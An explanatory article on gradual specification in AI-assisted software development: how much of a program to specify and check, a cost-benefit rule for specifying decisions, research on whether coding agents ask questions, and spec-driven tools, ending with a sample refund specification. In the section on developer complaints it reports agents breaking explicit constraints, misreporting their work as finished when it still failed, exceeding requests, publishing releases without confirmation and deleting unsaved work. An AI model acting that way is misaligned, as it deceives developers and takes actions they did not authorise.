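# Gradual Specification in AI-Assisted Software Development: Choosing How Closely to Oversee Generated Code

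## What gradual specification is

Gradual specification is a way of working with AI systems that write software. For each part of a program, a person chooses how much to decide in advance and how much of the result to check, and leaves the rest to the AI. What the person decides in advance goes into a specification (or spec), a statement of what the program must do. In *how to solve secure program synthesis*, von Hippel, Dougherty and colleagues suggest that a team could fully specify the code that handles credit card data and let the AI design the user interface. They also caution that anything, including interface design, can turn into a security problem.

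"Gradual specification" has no settled definition. *Code-to-Specification via Annotation*, a programmer's web page, uses the term for notes that a programmer attaches to existing code to state what it should do, even before there are enough notes for a machine to enforce. The name is an analogy with gradual typing. A type is a label for the kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or text. Some programming languages require types everywhere, while others do without them. Gradual typing lets a programmer add them only where they seem worth the trouble, so typed and untyped code can run together. Crichton (2018) argues that this suits how people program, because they often become sure of a variable's type only after working with it for a while.

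Applied to AI-written code, the term names the choice of oversight depth for each part of a program: how far down a person specifies and checks, from the program's purpose through its behaviour and design to individual lines of code. The analogy is imperfect. Leaving out a type label usually changes nothing about what the program does, whereas leaving out a requirement hands a decision to the AI. (Researchers have carried the gradual idea over to proofs about code as well, under the name gradual verification.)

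This choice barely existed while AI tools only completed code. Lahiri (2026) recalls in *Intent Formalization* that the tools of 2021 suggested single lines or small blocks, and developers reviewed each one before accepting it. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and tests code across a whole project with little human intervention, so a person may see nothing until the software runs. Lahiri writes that the human has gone from author to supervisor, and in many cases to a mere consumer of the code.

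In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the extreme case. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, defines it as building an application by telling an AI what to build, trying the result and asking for changes, without ever looking at the code. It recommends the technique for disposable software with a small audience, because the results often have problems with maintainability, correctness and security. Osmani, in *Agentic Engineering* (2026), complains that people now apply the term to anything from a weekend hack to a disciplined process in which agents write code under human oversight.

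In spec-driven development, by contrast, a person first writes a specification, usually in prose, or approves one that the agent has drafted. With GitHub's Spec Kit, one of the tools that *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes, the agent produces a detailed spec, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and finally the code. Teams differ in how much authority they give the specification once the code exists.

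### The set of programs that satisfy a specification

It is more useful to think of a specification as a description of many programs than of one. *Designing Specifications* (2015), an MIT course reading, describes an imaginary space in which each point is a possible implementation. A specification defines a region of that space, and each implementation lies inside or outside it.

Write P(S) for the set of programs that satisfy a specification S. Adding a requirement R keeps only the programs that satisfy both:

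P(S and R) = P(S) ∩ P(R)

So a new requirement either shrinks the set or, if the earlier requirements already implied it, leaves it unchanged. If R contradicts S, the set is empty because no program can satisfy both. One specification refines another when its set lies inside the other's.

*The Spec-Code Gap* gives the example of "Calculate the total price of an order", a request that a huge set of programs would satisfy. Some apply tax before the discount and some after, they round in different ways, and some include shipping. Requiring discounts to apply before tax rules out the programs that apply tax first, but rounding and shipping still vary. If the specification also requires rounding to the nearest cent and a separate line for shipping, the person who asked would, in this example, accept any program that remains.

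At that point the specification is sufficient, in the sense Hillel Wayne uses in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*. If A is the set of programs the person would accept, S is sufficient when every program in P(S) is also in A. Sufficiency therefore depends on who is asking. In Wayne's example, a businessperson asks for a tool to convert miles to kilometres. The request leaves open the programming language, whether the tool is a website or a phone app, and whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. If the businessperson would be happy with any of these versions, the one-line request is sufficient. Wayne assumes that whoever or whatever writes the program acts in good faith, which rules out a converter that also mines cryptocurrency.

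An open decision is any way in which two programs in P(S) differ. Because the agent delivers one program, it makes every open decision, including those nobody noticed were open.

Some of the decisions a specification leaves open affect the program's output. MIT's example is a function that finds the position of a value in a list. If the value occurs twice, a program that searches from the front and one that searches from the back return different positions. A specification that requires only "a position where the value occurs" allows both programs, while one that requires the lowest such position excludes the second. Other open decisions don't affect the output. Panchekha lists seven ways to compute the Fibonacci numbers (the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, in which each number is the sum of the two before it), from plain recursion to methods that use matrices. All seven satisfy the same definition,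 but some are far slower than others.

Programmers often say that a sufficiently detailed spec is code. Von Hippel and colleagues agree, arguing that a plan detailed enough to be unambiguous is equivalent to the program. Wayne replies that spec and code stay distinct as long as more than one program satisfies the spec. The Fibonacci example supports Wayne, because its definition is unambiguous about every output but seven programs still satisfy it. A specification would be equivalent to the code only if it also dictated every step of the method, and hardly anybody needs one that detailed.

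### What an ordinary request leaves open

In *How Might Generative AI Change Programming?*, Tratt (2022) shows how much a request omits by imagining a program you like with all its hashmaps replaced by arrays. A hashmap finds an entry by its key in roughly the same time however many entries it holds, while with an array the program may have to check the entries one by one. The altered program would have exactly the same functionality but would probably be unpleasantly slow. The hashmaps were therefore part of what the user wanted, yet very few non-programmers would have thought to ask for them. Tratt concludes that users' specifications are almost never complete, and that people discover and fill the gaps by programming.

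Tratt also doubted that AI would get far beyond small pieces of code unless it had specifications about as long as the programs themselves. That forecast has not held up, since agents now build whole applications from short requests. The point about gaps has become more important, because agents fill every gap that a short request leaves.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to "let staff refund an order". Among the decisions this leaves open are:

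- who may issue a refund, and up to what amount
- how long after the purchase a refund remains possible
- whether staff can refund single items or only the whole order, and what happens to the delivery charge
- what customers get back if they paid partly with a voucher: money, a new voucher or some of each
- how to round, for instance when a €10 discount covered three equal items and the customer returns one
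- what happens if two members of staff refund the same order at the same moment, or if the connection to the payment company drops halfway
- how the program stores refunds, and whether it records who issued each one and why
- what the page looks like, and what it asks before the money moves

Any refund feature the agent delivers will contain some answer to each of these. There is also a gap of the kind Tratt describes, since nobody has said how quickly the page must find one order among a million.

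Professional experience alone does not close such gaps. *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025) examined what programmers write when they ask an AI for an entire codebase. Fourteen prompts focused on screens and how users interact with them, and six were narrow feature requests. The prompts consistently included too little about robustness, which matters when, for example, a connection drops halfway through a refund.

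A small ambiguity is enough to produce the wrong program. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another drops every number that appears more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. An AI model will typically write code for the first reading, and the code will look right to a person who meant the second. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, describe the same problem for a whole feature. In their fictional example, a conference organiser asks an agent to control who can see what on a website for reviewing papers. The agent's long written plan hides the reviewers' names from authors but not the authors' names from reviewers, and the organiser accepts it without noticing that there was a choice.

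*SWE-Clar* (2026) measured how much missing requirements reduce coding agents' success. Li, Wang and colleagues built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000, and gave the agents an incomplete first request for each task. A second AI system with the complete requirements played the client. The researchers tested two models under three conditions and counted a task as passed only if the software passed every acceptance test.

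| Model | No questions to the client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The method partly explains the lowest figures. The tests depend on details such as how to start the program and what form its output takes, and an agent that cannot ask may guess these wrong and fail even if a client would have liked the software. But the agents that could ask had instructions to ask about these details, so the remaining gap between their results and the last column more likely comes from requirements that they never asked about or did not understand. Even with all the information, GPT-5.6 Luna failed a quarter of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash slightly more, and no specification would have prevented those failures.

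This does not mean that the client should write everything down first. In the original Upwork conversations, clients revealed some requirements after the first request. On average, 69% of these came out in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest came later. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) gives a general reason: a large system involves many small design decisions, and nobody can know them all in advance.

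### Forms of specification and what can check them

A requirement can take many forms, from a sentence to a formula. These forms differ in how much of a program's behavior they specify and in what can check the program against them. The table uses the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list.

| Form | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | "Return the largest number in a list." | A person who tries the program or reads its code |
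| Prose specification | The same, plus "If the list is empty, report an error." | A person, or another AI system, who compares text and program |
| Example, written as a test | For the list 1, 3, 2 the result is 3 | A test run on that one input |
| Property-based test | The result is in the list, and no number in the list exceeds it | A test run on thousands of random lists |
| Contract | Before: the list is not empty. After: the result is in the list, and no number in it is larger | A check at every call while the program runs, or a verifier |
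| Complete formal specification | Conditions in logic that settle the result for every possible list, including an empty one | A verifier |

A verifier is a program that checks a mathematical proof that code meets its formal specification. The proof covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. Lahiri adds small languages designed for a single kind of task as one more form at the far end. In these languages, the specification is complete enough for software to generate correct code from it.

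A single test constrains very little. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives a program that ignores minus signs and returns the largest number left. It passes the test on 1, 3, 2, but given 1 and −5 it returns 5, which is not in the list. The property in the table's fourth row excludes this program, and testing that property on random lists with negative numbers would quickly expose the error. Types, the labels from gradual typing, also belong on this scale. A type checker can guarantee that the function returns a number, but in most languages it is hard to write a type that requires the number to come from the list.

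A formal specification can still be incomplete. Computer Things also writes the maximum as a logical formula, then points out that the formula doesn't define the result for an empty set, so programs could handle that case differently and all conform. A specification also doesn't determine how it must be checked. A team can check the same statement about the largest number with a few tests, a property-based test or a proof, and can start with an easy check and move to a stronger one later without changing the specification.

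Prose, by contrast, can state any requirement on the refund list, including the look of the page, but Lahiri observes that the prose used in spec-driven tools cannot be checked mechanically. Another AI system can compare the document with the code, but its judgement may also be wrong.

Formal specification takes a lot of work, which is the main reason people do not formally specify everything. Tratt thinks a complete formal specification is at least as hard to produce as the program, because it needs all the same information and usually more, to make proofs possible. Livshits says in *The Specification Spectrum* that for a messy real-world application, the formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. AI systems can now draft such specifications, which saves labour, but somebody still has to know whether the draft matches what they meant.

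### How far down to go

Programmers have long worked from a loose statement towards a precise one. In 1971 Niklaus Wirth described stepwise refinement, in which a programmer repeatedly splits a task into smaller ones and makes a design decision at each step. In the 1980s Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract, which attaches to each function the conditions that must hold before it runs and those it guarantees afterwards. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2022) still teach students to treat a specification as a contract and to ignore the inner workings of the parts they depend on. The database language SQL set a precedent for leaving decisions to a machine, since the user states in a query which data they want and the database determines how to find it. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* recommends the same arrangement for more of programming, with a person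 adding detail only where the automatic result falls short.

Panchekha describes all programming as writing finer and finer sub-specifications, until one is as small as "increment x". For a web page, the top-level specification is that the page should be attractive and usable, which nobody knows how to state in logic. At the next level, the designer chooses two columns, with toolbars and a footer. The designer then arranges the links in the footer and, at the lowest level, picks a particular shade of blue. A machine can often check the lower levels even though it cannot check the top one. Oversight depth is the level at which a person stops and lets the agent carry on.

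Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, calls the open choices "degrees of freedom" and argues that people should leave as few as they can, because an agent cannot be trusted with any that matter. He recommends giving the agent automatic checks for correctness, speed and whatever else a tool can measure. He knows of no good automatic check for a program's architecture, needless complexity or the polish of its interface, and leaves those to human direction. *The Spec-Code Gap* describes a drawback of close specification, which is that instructions tuned closely to one model may hold back a better one. The two positions are closer than they look, because Regehr's rule covers only choices that are important for the software's use, and a person who would accept any of the remaining programs loses nothing by leaving the choice open.

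People also differ in which choices they care about. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports on SIDECAR, a tool that shows users the decisions a coding agent is making while it works. Several participants learned from it what their prompts had left out. One, a designer with no coding background, saw real gaps in her application's algorithm but didn't want to deal with them: "I just wanted a sign-up list with menu suggestions." She would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and font. If she were in charge of the shop's refund page, she might specify every margin and leave the rounding to the agent, while the shop's accountant would probably do the reverse.

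## Choosing which decisions to keep

On the website Essence of Software, Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, gives two reasons to question dividing the work by level, with a person making the big decisions and the agent filling in the details. The dividing line keeps moving as models improve, and an AI system may do some high-level design well while some low-level code needs a person's skill. A small detail can also matter a great deal, as rounding does to the shop's accountant.

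It works better to sort decisions by what happens if the agent gets them wrong. The person fixes some by writing the answer into the specification. For others, the specification tells the agent to stop and ask. The agent makes the rest alone. For the shop owner, the procedure could run like this:

1. List the decisions that the request leaves open. The agent can draft the list, and there are methods such as *CONTRA* (2026) for picking out questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour.
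2. Cross off those where any reasonable choice would do. The agent may make these alone.
3. For each of the others, estimate what a wrong choice would cost and how likely the agent is to make one.
4. If the expected loss outweighs the work of specifying and somebody knows the answer, write it down.
5. If the loss could be large but the answer depends on something the agent will only discover during the work, tell it to ask.
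6. Leave what remains to the agent, and have it list the choices it made.
7. Add a general instruction to ask about any unlisted decision that involves money, personal data or a step nobody can undo.

### Five things to consider

The harm from a wrong choice is the easiest factor to judge. If any employee can refund any amount, one careless or dishonest person can cost the shop thousands of euros. If the refund page sorts orders by date when staff would have preferred to sort by customer name, they lose a few seconds each time they use it.

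How easily a decision can be reversed can matter more than the immediate harm from getting it wrong. The owner can change the sorting in a minute, but if the program never recorded who issued each refund, no later change will recover the names. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models, about half of them in software engineering, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. One of Anthropic's own models made these judgements, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that requiring agents to ask before every irreversible step would rarely interrupt the work.

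Some errors also stay hidden for a long time. Anyone who opens the page will see a misplaced button, but a refund that is one cent off may go unnoticed until the accountant closes the year. Agents are poor at finding such errors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested them on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. When asked to review the work, they could barely tell correct work from incorrect work. A single outside message that something was wrong recovered part of the lost performance.

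The agent may also lack knowledge needed for the decision. It can read the shop's code, but it cannot know what the owner promised customers when the vouchers went on sale. The survey *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of making a program faster, where the right compromise can depend on outside factors such as the hardware, so a high degree of autonomy may be undesirable. As a rule of thumb for short requests, *RealSWE* (2026) recommends stating the desired behaviour when asking for a bug fix and the motivation when asking for a new feature. The tests behind this rule left out the strongest models, but the person asking often knows the desired behaviour and the motivation, and the code may not reveal them.

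Finally, an agent may know exactly what the owner wants and still be bad at building it. For example, it may mishandle two staff members refunding the same order at the same moment, because timing errors are hard to reproduce and easy to miss. Writing the requirement in more detail does little to prevent such errors, and a test helps more. Published lists of what AI does badly go out of date within months, so a team's record of its own agent's failures is probably a better guide.

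For the refund feature, the sorting might come out as follows.

| Decision | Reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue refunds, and up to what amount | A wrong choice is expensive, and the owner knows the answer | The owner, in advance |
| What customers get back if they paid partly with a voucher | The error could go unnoticed for months, and the code does not contain the rule | The owner, in advance |
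| What to do if the payment company cannot refund part of a payment | The agent will learn this only when it connects the two systems | The agent asks |
| Whether to convert old refund records to a new format | A faulty conversion may destroy data | The agent asks |
| How the page arranges the items in an order | Staff will see it at once, and it is quick to change | The agent |

### When specifying is worth the work

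These considerations feed into a simple rule: specify a decision when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of specifying it. Write p₀ for the chance that the agent chooses wrongly if the decision is open, p₁ for the chance that the result is still wrong if the specification settles it, L for the hours lost to a wrong choice, and c for the hours it takes to specify. Then specifying pays when

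(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

What the agent knows and how well it does such tasks determine p₀. L accounts for how much harm a wrong choice would do, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would go unnoticed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stating the voucher rule reduces the agent's chance of getting it wrong from 0.30 to 0.05. A mistake takes the owner 40 hours to fix, because they have to find the affected orders, correct the payments and write to customers. Stating the rule takes 1 hour and saves (0.30 − 0.05) × 40 = 10 hours of repair work on average.

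Suppose the owner of a project has a 0.6 chance of disliking the button colour an agent picks, but no chance of disliking a colour they specify themselves. If changing the colour takes six minutes, or 0.1 hours, specifying it in advance saves 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 hours on average. If choosing and describing the colour takes 0.25 hours, the owner should let the agent pick and change the colour later if necessary.

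Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the rule often gives the same answer across a wide range of them. Specifying the voucher rule breaks even at a loss of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 hours, so the owner could have overestimated the damage almost tenfold and still be right to write it down.

The formula also shows how much early detection is worth. Suppose a trial run has an 80% chance of catching a wrong voucher rule when it would take 2 hours to fix instead of 40. The average loss from a mistake drops to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 hours, so stating the rule now saves an average of 2.4 hours. That is still more than the time it takes to state the rule, but the trial run removes most of the benefit.

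An average is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a wrong choice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing every customer's card details, the expected loss in hours may look modest even though the shop might not survive the event. The owner should fix such decisions whatever the formula gives. (A flaw in a part left open can also cause this kind of damage elsewhere in the program.)

### Whether agents ask

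The procedure relies on agents to ask when they should. Gu and colleagues describe highly autonomous AI as deferring to a person only when needed or for a final check. In practice, agents have tended to guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) observed in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that coding agents could ask the user questions but rarely did so at the right time.

To measure this, they took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary pieces of information in each. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of these gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the software engineering tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, and 9% when it had to work out what to ask. They built the tasks so that nobody could pass one by guessing, which makes the drop steeper than it would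 be in ordinary work.

Many of the gaps became apparent only after work began. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but asked about 11% when it had only the task description. Asking questions before work starts therefore can't replace the instruction to ask along the way.

Newer models do much better on this test. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GPT-5.4 scores about 10 out of 100 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 38, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77 and Muse Wonder 1.0 nearly 80. These scores come from agents instructed to ask about anything they cannot find out for themselves, which is a good reason to include such an instruction in a specification.

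In longer conversations, models vary widely in how often they ask for input. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Journey*, gave thirteen models long programming jobs with simulated users who revealed their requirements bit by bit. Claude Opus 5 asked for input on 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, and seven of the thirteen stayed below 20%. Models that asked more often did not reliably produce better software. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed about 52% of the tests for new functions, while Hy3 asked on 54% of its turns and passed 39%.

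What agents ask about may explain some of this. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf and classified 609 of their questions. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. Useless questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's context with irrelevant answers, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026).

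How much an agent's questions help also depends on who answers them. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the models passed an average of 78.5% of the tests for new functions when the simulated user was a software architect, but 23% on the same tasks when the user could not code. When the models had all the requirements at the start, they did worse than with the architect but better than with any of the other three kinds of user. A shop owner who tells the agent to ask about database locking may gain little, because the owner cannot give a useful answer. The owner would do better to state the result that matters, such as that no order is ever refunded twice, and leave the method to the agent.

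An agent can still get a requirement wrong after the client has explained it. In the Upwork experiment described earlier, where agents were told to question the client first, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also quizzed the agents on what the client wanted. Even when the client had fully disclosed a requirement in response to their questions, the models answered incorrectly in 3% to 6% of cases.

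Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging but less precise. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

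If the owner has already thought of a decision and knows the answer, it is better to state it than to hope the agent asks. Suppose an agent has an even chance of asking about vouchers, answering takes 0.1 hours, and an answer works as well as a written rule. Waiting for the question then saves 0.5 × (10 − 0.1), or about 5 hours on average, while writing the rule down saves a net 9 hours.

### What developers complain about

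Writing a decision down does not guarantee that the agent will respect it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for misalignment, defined as a breakdown that becomes visible because the developer corrects the agent or objects. An AI model read each session and proposed episodes of misalignment, then a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

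The researchers sorted the episodes into seven main categories. An episode could belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
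| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared a feature finished that still failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke something that had worked before |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed stored temporary files for an error in one particular file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed code when the developer had only asked a question |
| Bungled a command | 2.9% | Used the wrong file path |

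Tang and colleagues attributed only 15.4% of all episodes to an underspecified instruction, compared with 36.5% to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They could not determine the cause of another 26.9%. Among episodes where the agent misread the developer, however, the share attributed to an underspecified instruction was 44.1%. These shares are approximate because the AI model that assigned causes matched the experts' verdict in only 72% of a sample.

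On these figures, an unchecked specification saves less time than the voucher calculation assumed. If the agent ignored the written rule often enough to leave a 0.20 chance of error, stating the rule would save 4 hours instead of 10. That would still justify an hour's work, but the owner would benefit from spending part of that hour on a test. However, the study probably undercounts gaps in requests, because its data omits choices by the agent that developers never noticed and so never complained about.

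In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only effort and trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these the agent overstepped its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work not yet saved to the project's history. Developers can instruct the agent to ask before taking such steps, but some agents will disobey that instruction too, so a technical block on the command is safer.

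Only 9.3% of the misalignment episodes had a visible resolution in the conversation. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Misalignment per message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of what remained. Constraints were broken in 49.5% of episodes when developers worked with agents through a text terminal, where they tend to delegate larger tasks, and in 32.3% when they worked inside a code editor. The sessions predate the newest models and came from people who had chosen to publish their logs.

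### The cost of saying too much

If agents guess at what is missing, it is tempting to specify everything. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that this is a mistake, because total cost has a minimum at moderate completeness. With almost no specification, starting is cheap, but the person then pays in repeated rounds of reviewing, explaining and correcting. With a complete formal specification, there is less to correct, but the writing is expensive. Total cost is the sum of the two:

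total cost = cost of specifying + cost of reviewing and correcting

As the specification grows, the first term rises and the second falls. Their sum is lowest where one more requirement would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second, which is the expected-loss rule applied to the next requirement. The article gives no measurements, and the curves in the version republished in Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* are sketches. In them, the minimum is lower when agents help write the specification, because each requirement then takes less effort.

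A minimum in the middle depends on each added requirement helping less than the last. That is plausible if a team states its most valuable requirements first, as the sorting procedure encourages, but the minimum will fall at a different point for each kind of work. For a small, well-bounded task, O'Reilly suggests a goal, a few examples, some explicit non-goals and clear acceptance criteria. Predictable work, such as moving data between two systems, justifies a more detailed specification because it is easy to test. In exploratory work, it is better to specify less and to set boundaries rather than describe the outcome. When several agents pass work to one another, O'Reilly recommends strict rules for every handover, since each agent treats what it receives as correct and misunderstandings accumulate.

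Each extra requirement takes time to write and adds to the text the agent has to work with. O'Reilly cites research by the company Chroma, which found that models become less reliable as their input grows, even on simple tasks. Old instructions can also mislead the agent. Suppose the shop's first design document promises cash for returned vouchers, a later one promises a new voucher, and an example written in between shows a mixture of the two. The owner knows which is current, but an agent that receives all three may follow the wrong one or try to satisfy them all.

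O'Reilly's solution is to remove parts of the specification over time. A detailed plan is useful before the code exists, but once there are working functions and tests, developers should delete text that only repeats what they do. They should keep what the code expresses badly, such as business reasons, non-goals, safety constraints and agreements with outside parties.

Extra detail can also be wrong. If the owner specifies each step of a refund calculation and gets one wrong, an agent that follows the specification will produce coherent code that passes every check derived from it. The team then has to correct both the specification and the program.

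### Parts that can have different depths

The owner can specify vouchers closely and leave the rest of the shop to an agent only if the voucher rules are kept in their own part of the code. If they are scattered through the code for orders, customers and payments, an agent that is free to reorganise the order page may change what customers get back.

Such scattering is common, and Jackson thinks the usual way of organising software causes it. Programmers tend to group code by the things it deals with, such as users and articles in a blogging application, but many functions do not belong to any one of these. Marking an article as a favourite, for example, concerns both users and articles, and in one project Jackson looked at, its code was split between the two. In *Beyond Objects*, Jackson (2026) even claims that almost no computation can be satisfactorily assigned to a single object of this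 kind, and that programmers therefore often choose a place arbitrarily.

Meng and Jackson (2025), in *What You See Is What It Does*, propose dividing a program by purpose instead, into parts they call concepts. Each concept serves one purpose that users would recognise, such as favouriting or checking passwords, and has its own data and actions. Concepts never call each other or read each other's data. Separate rules, called synchronizations, connect them. Each rule has the form "when these actions happen, and these conditions hold, carry out those actions".

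In the shop, vouchers, payments and notifications could each be a concept. One synchronization might be a rule that when staff approve a refund and a voucher covered part of the price, the software issues a new voucher for that part. The owner can specify the voucher concept and this rule in full detail while leaving the notifications entirely to the agent. Meng and Jackson quote an earlier version of this idea from the computer scientist David Parnas, who proposed in the 1970s that each module of a program should be built around the knowledge of one design decision. Such a module is also a convenient unit for deciding how much to specify.

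To try out the method, Meng and Jackson rebuilt the server side of Conduit, a blogging application that programmers use to compare web technologies. They wrote it by hand, then had an AI model generate a second version. For each concept, they gave the model only that concept's material, and almost all of these steps succeeded on the first attempt. The synchronizations took several rounds. Some were missing, including one to ensure that only a comment's author can delete it, which the standard tests did not check.

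One bug shows why the connecting rules need as much attention as the parts. The program created a new user's account before checking the password. If the password was unacceptable, registration failed, and a second attempt with the same name also failed because the name was now taken. Each concept met its specification, but the rules called them in the wrong order. The AI model fixed the bug by changing one synchronization and adding two, without altering any concept.

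Separation thus protects only properties that belong to a single part. The password concept can guarantee that a wrong password never works. Whether the program asks for a password before someone deletes a post depends on the synchronizations, so a person who cares about that has to specify them too. Splitting behaviour into many small rules also makes it harder to see at a glance everything a single request sets off.

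Conduit is a small application, and Meng and Jackson had not compared their version systematically with others. Their slides, *challenges of AI-based software development* (2026), contrast this kind of redesign with "automate the mess", where agents get wide access to existing code and find their own way through it. Most shops already have such code and will not rebuild it just for a refund page. They can still move the voucher rules into a separate module before giving an agent wide access to the rest. Until they do, every part that can affect a voucher refund needs checking as closely as the voucher rules themselves.

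## Writing a specification in prose and placing the checkpoints

After sorting the decisions, the shop owner can write down the ones worth specifying and give them to a coding agent. Several tools have the agent draft a series of documents, each more technical than the last, and stop at checkpoints until a person approves what it has produced. Four examples are Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub; Kiro, Amazon's programming environment; OpenSpec, another open-source tool; and a written method that the company Tessl publishes for agents to follow.

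### What the tools produce and where they stop

In all four, the person supplies a short request and the agent does most of the writing. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) explains that with Spec Kit, the agent generates the full specification from a high-level prompt. The person's job is then to look for missing cases and check whether the plan allows for real-world constraints. GitHub considers this review as important as steering.

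The table summarises the current instructions in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* and *Workflows* for Spec Kit, Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*, OpenSpec's *Core Concepts at a Glance* and Tessl's *Spec-Driven Development Tile*.

| Tool | Documents the agent drafts | Where it stops | What the person can change there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit | Project principles, specification, technical plan, task list | After the specification and after the plan | The document, before approving or rejecting it |
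| Kiro | Requirements, design, task list | After each document | Missing cases and acceptance criteria; then architecture and technology; then the priority of tasks and which are optional |
| OpenSpec | Proposal, changes to the specification, design, task list | Before coding, until the person gives the command to build | Any document, even after coding has begun |
| Tessl's method | Specification with links to tests | After the specification | Anything the agent misunderstood, followed by a fresh confirmation |

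Spec Kit's two stops belong to a built-in workflow that runs all the steps in sequence. People can instead type a command for each step, and the agent then waits after every document. For production features, GitHub recommends three additional checks, each with its own command. The first has the agent ask about anything underspecified and add the answers to the specification. The second generates a checklist for judging whether the requirements are complete, clear and consistent, and the third looks for conflicts between the specification, the plan and the tasks. If the reviewer has left a box on the checklist unticked, the agent asks before it starts coding. After coding, another command compares the code with the documents and adds a task for anything missing.

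Kiro writes its requirements in a fixed pattern, "WHEN … THE SYSTEM SHALL …", which makes them easier to turn into tests. OpenSpec can compare the finished code with the documents and report, for instance, that a required case has no test. According to OpenSpec's *Workflows*, such a warning does not prevent anyone from closing the job. In Tessl's method, the agent interviews the person one question at a time before it drafts anything.

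### What to build and how to build it

The early documents state what the software should do and why, while the later ones explain how to build it. GitHub tells users to keep technology out of the specification. Its example is Taskify, an application for managing a team's tasks. The request for the specification includes five users, three sample projects and no login in the first phase. Only the later request for the plan includes the choice of database and programming frameworks.

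One advantage of separating the requirements from the design is that different people can judge each. For a new product feature, Kiro suggests going through the requirements with the product manager and the design with the engineers. The shop owner can say whether an assistant should be able to refund €200, but probably has no opinion on which database should record it.

Some requirements involve both what users notice and how the software is built. Staff notice how fast the refund page finds an order, but that speed depends on technical choices such as the hashmaps in Tratt's example. *Spec-Driven Development* assigns speed and security to the plan, so an owner who approved only the specification might never see those requirements. It is safer to put anything a user would notice, including how long they wait, in the specification and leave the method to the plan.

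Kiro also lets a team write the design before the requirements. Kiro's *Best practices* recommends this order if the architecture already exists or if the system must meet strict limits on speed or capacity, or strict rules on legal compliance. Kiro's *Tech design first* (2026) explains that the person chooses how much architectural detail to provide, and the agent then derives requirements that the design can meet. To switch the order later, a team has to start a new specification, though it can copy material from the old one.

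### A specification for refunds

For the shop, a first version might read as follows.

> **Refunds**
>
> Purpose: Staff can refund all or part of an order without asking the owner, and the accountant can check every refund afterwards.
>
> Acceptance criteria:
>
> 1. An assistant can issue a refund of up to €100. A larger refund waits until a manager approves it.
> 2. If the customer paid partly with a voucher, the software refunds that part as a new voucher and the rest to the original payment method.
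> 3. The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid, even if two staff members refund it at the same time.
> 4. The software records who issued each refund, when, for how much and why.
>
> Not included: Delivery charges, which staff will continue to refund by hand.
>
> Left to the agent: How the page arranges the items in an order.

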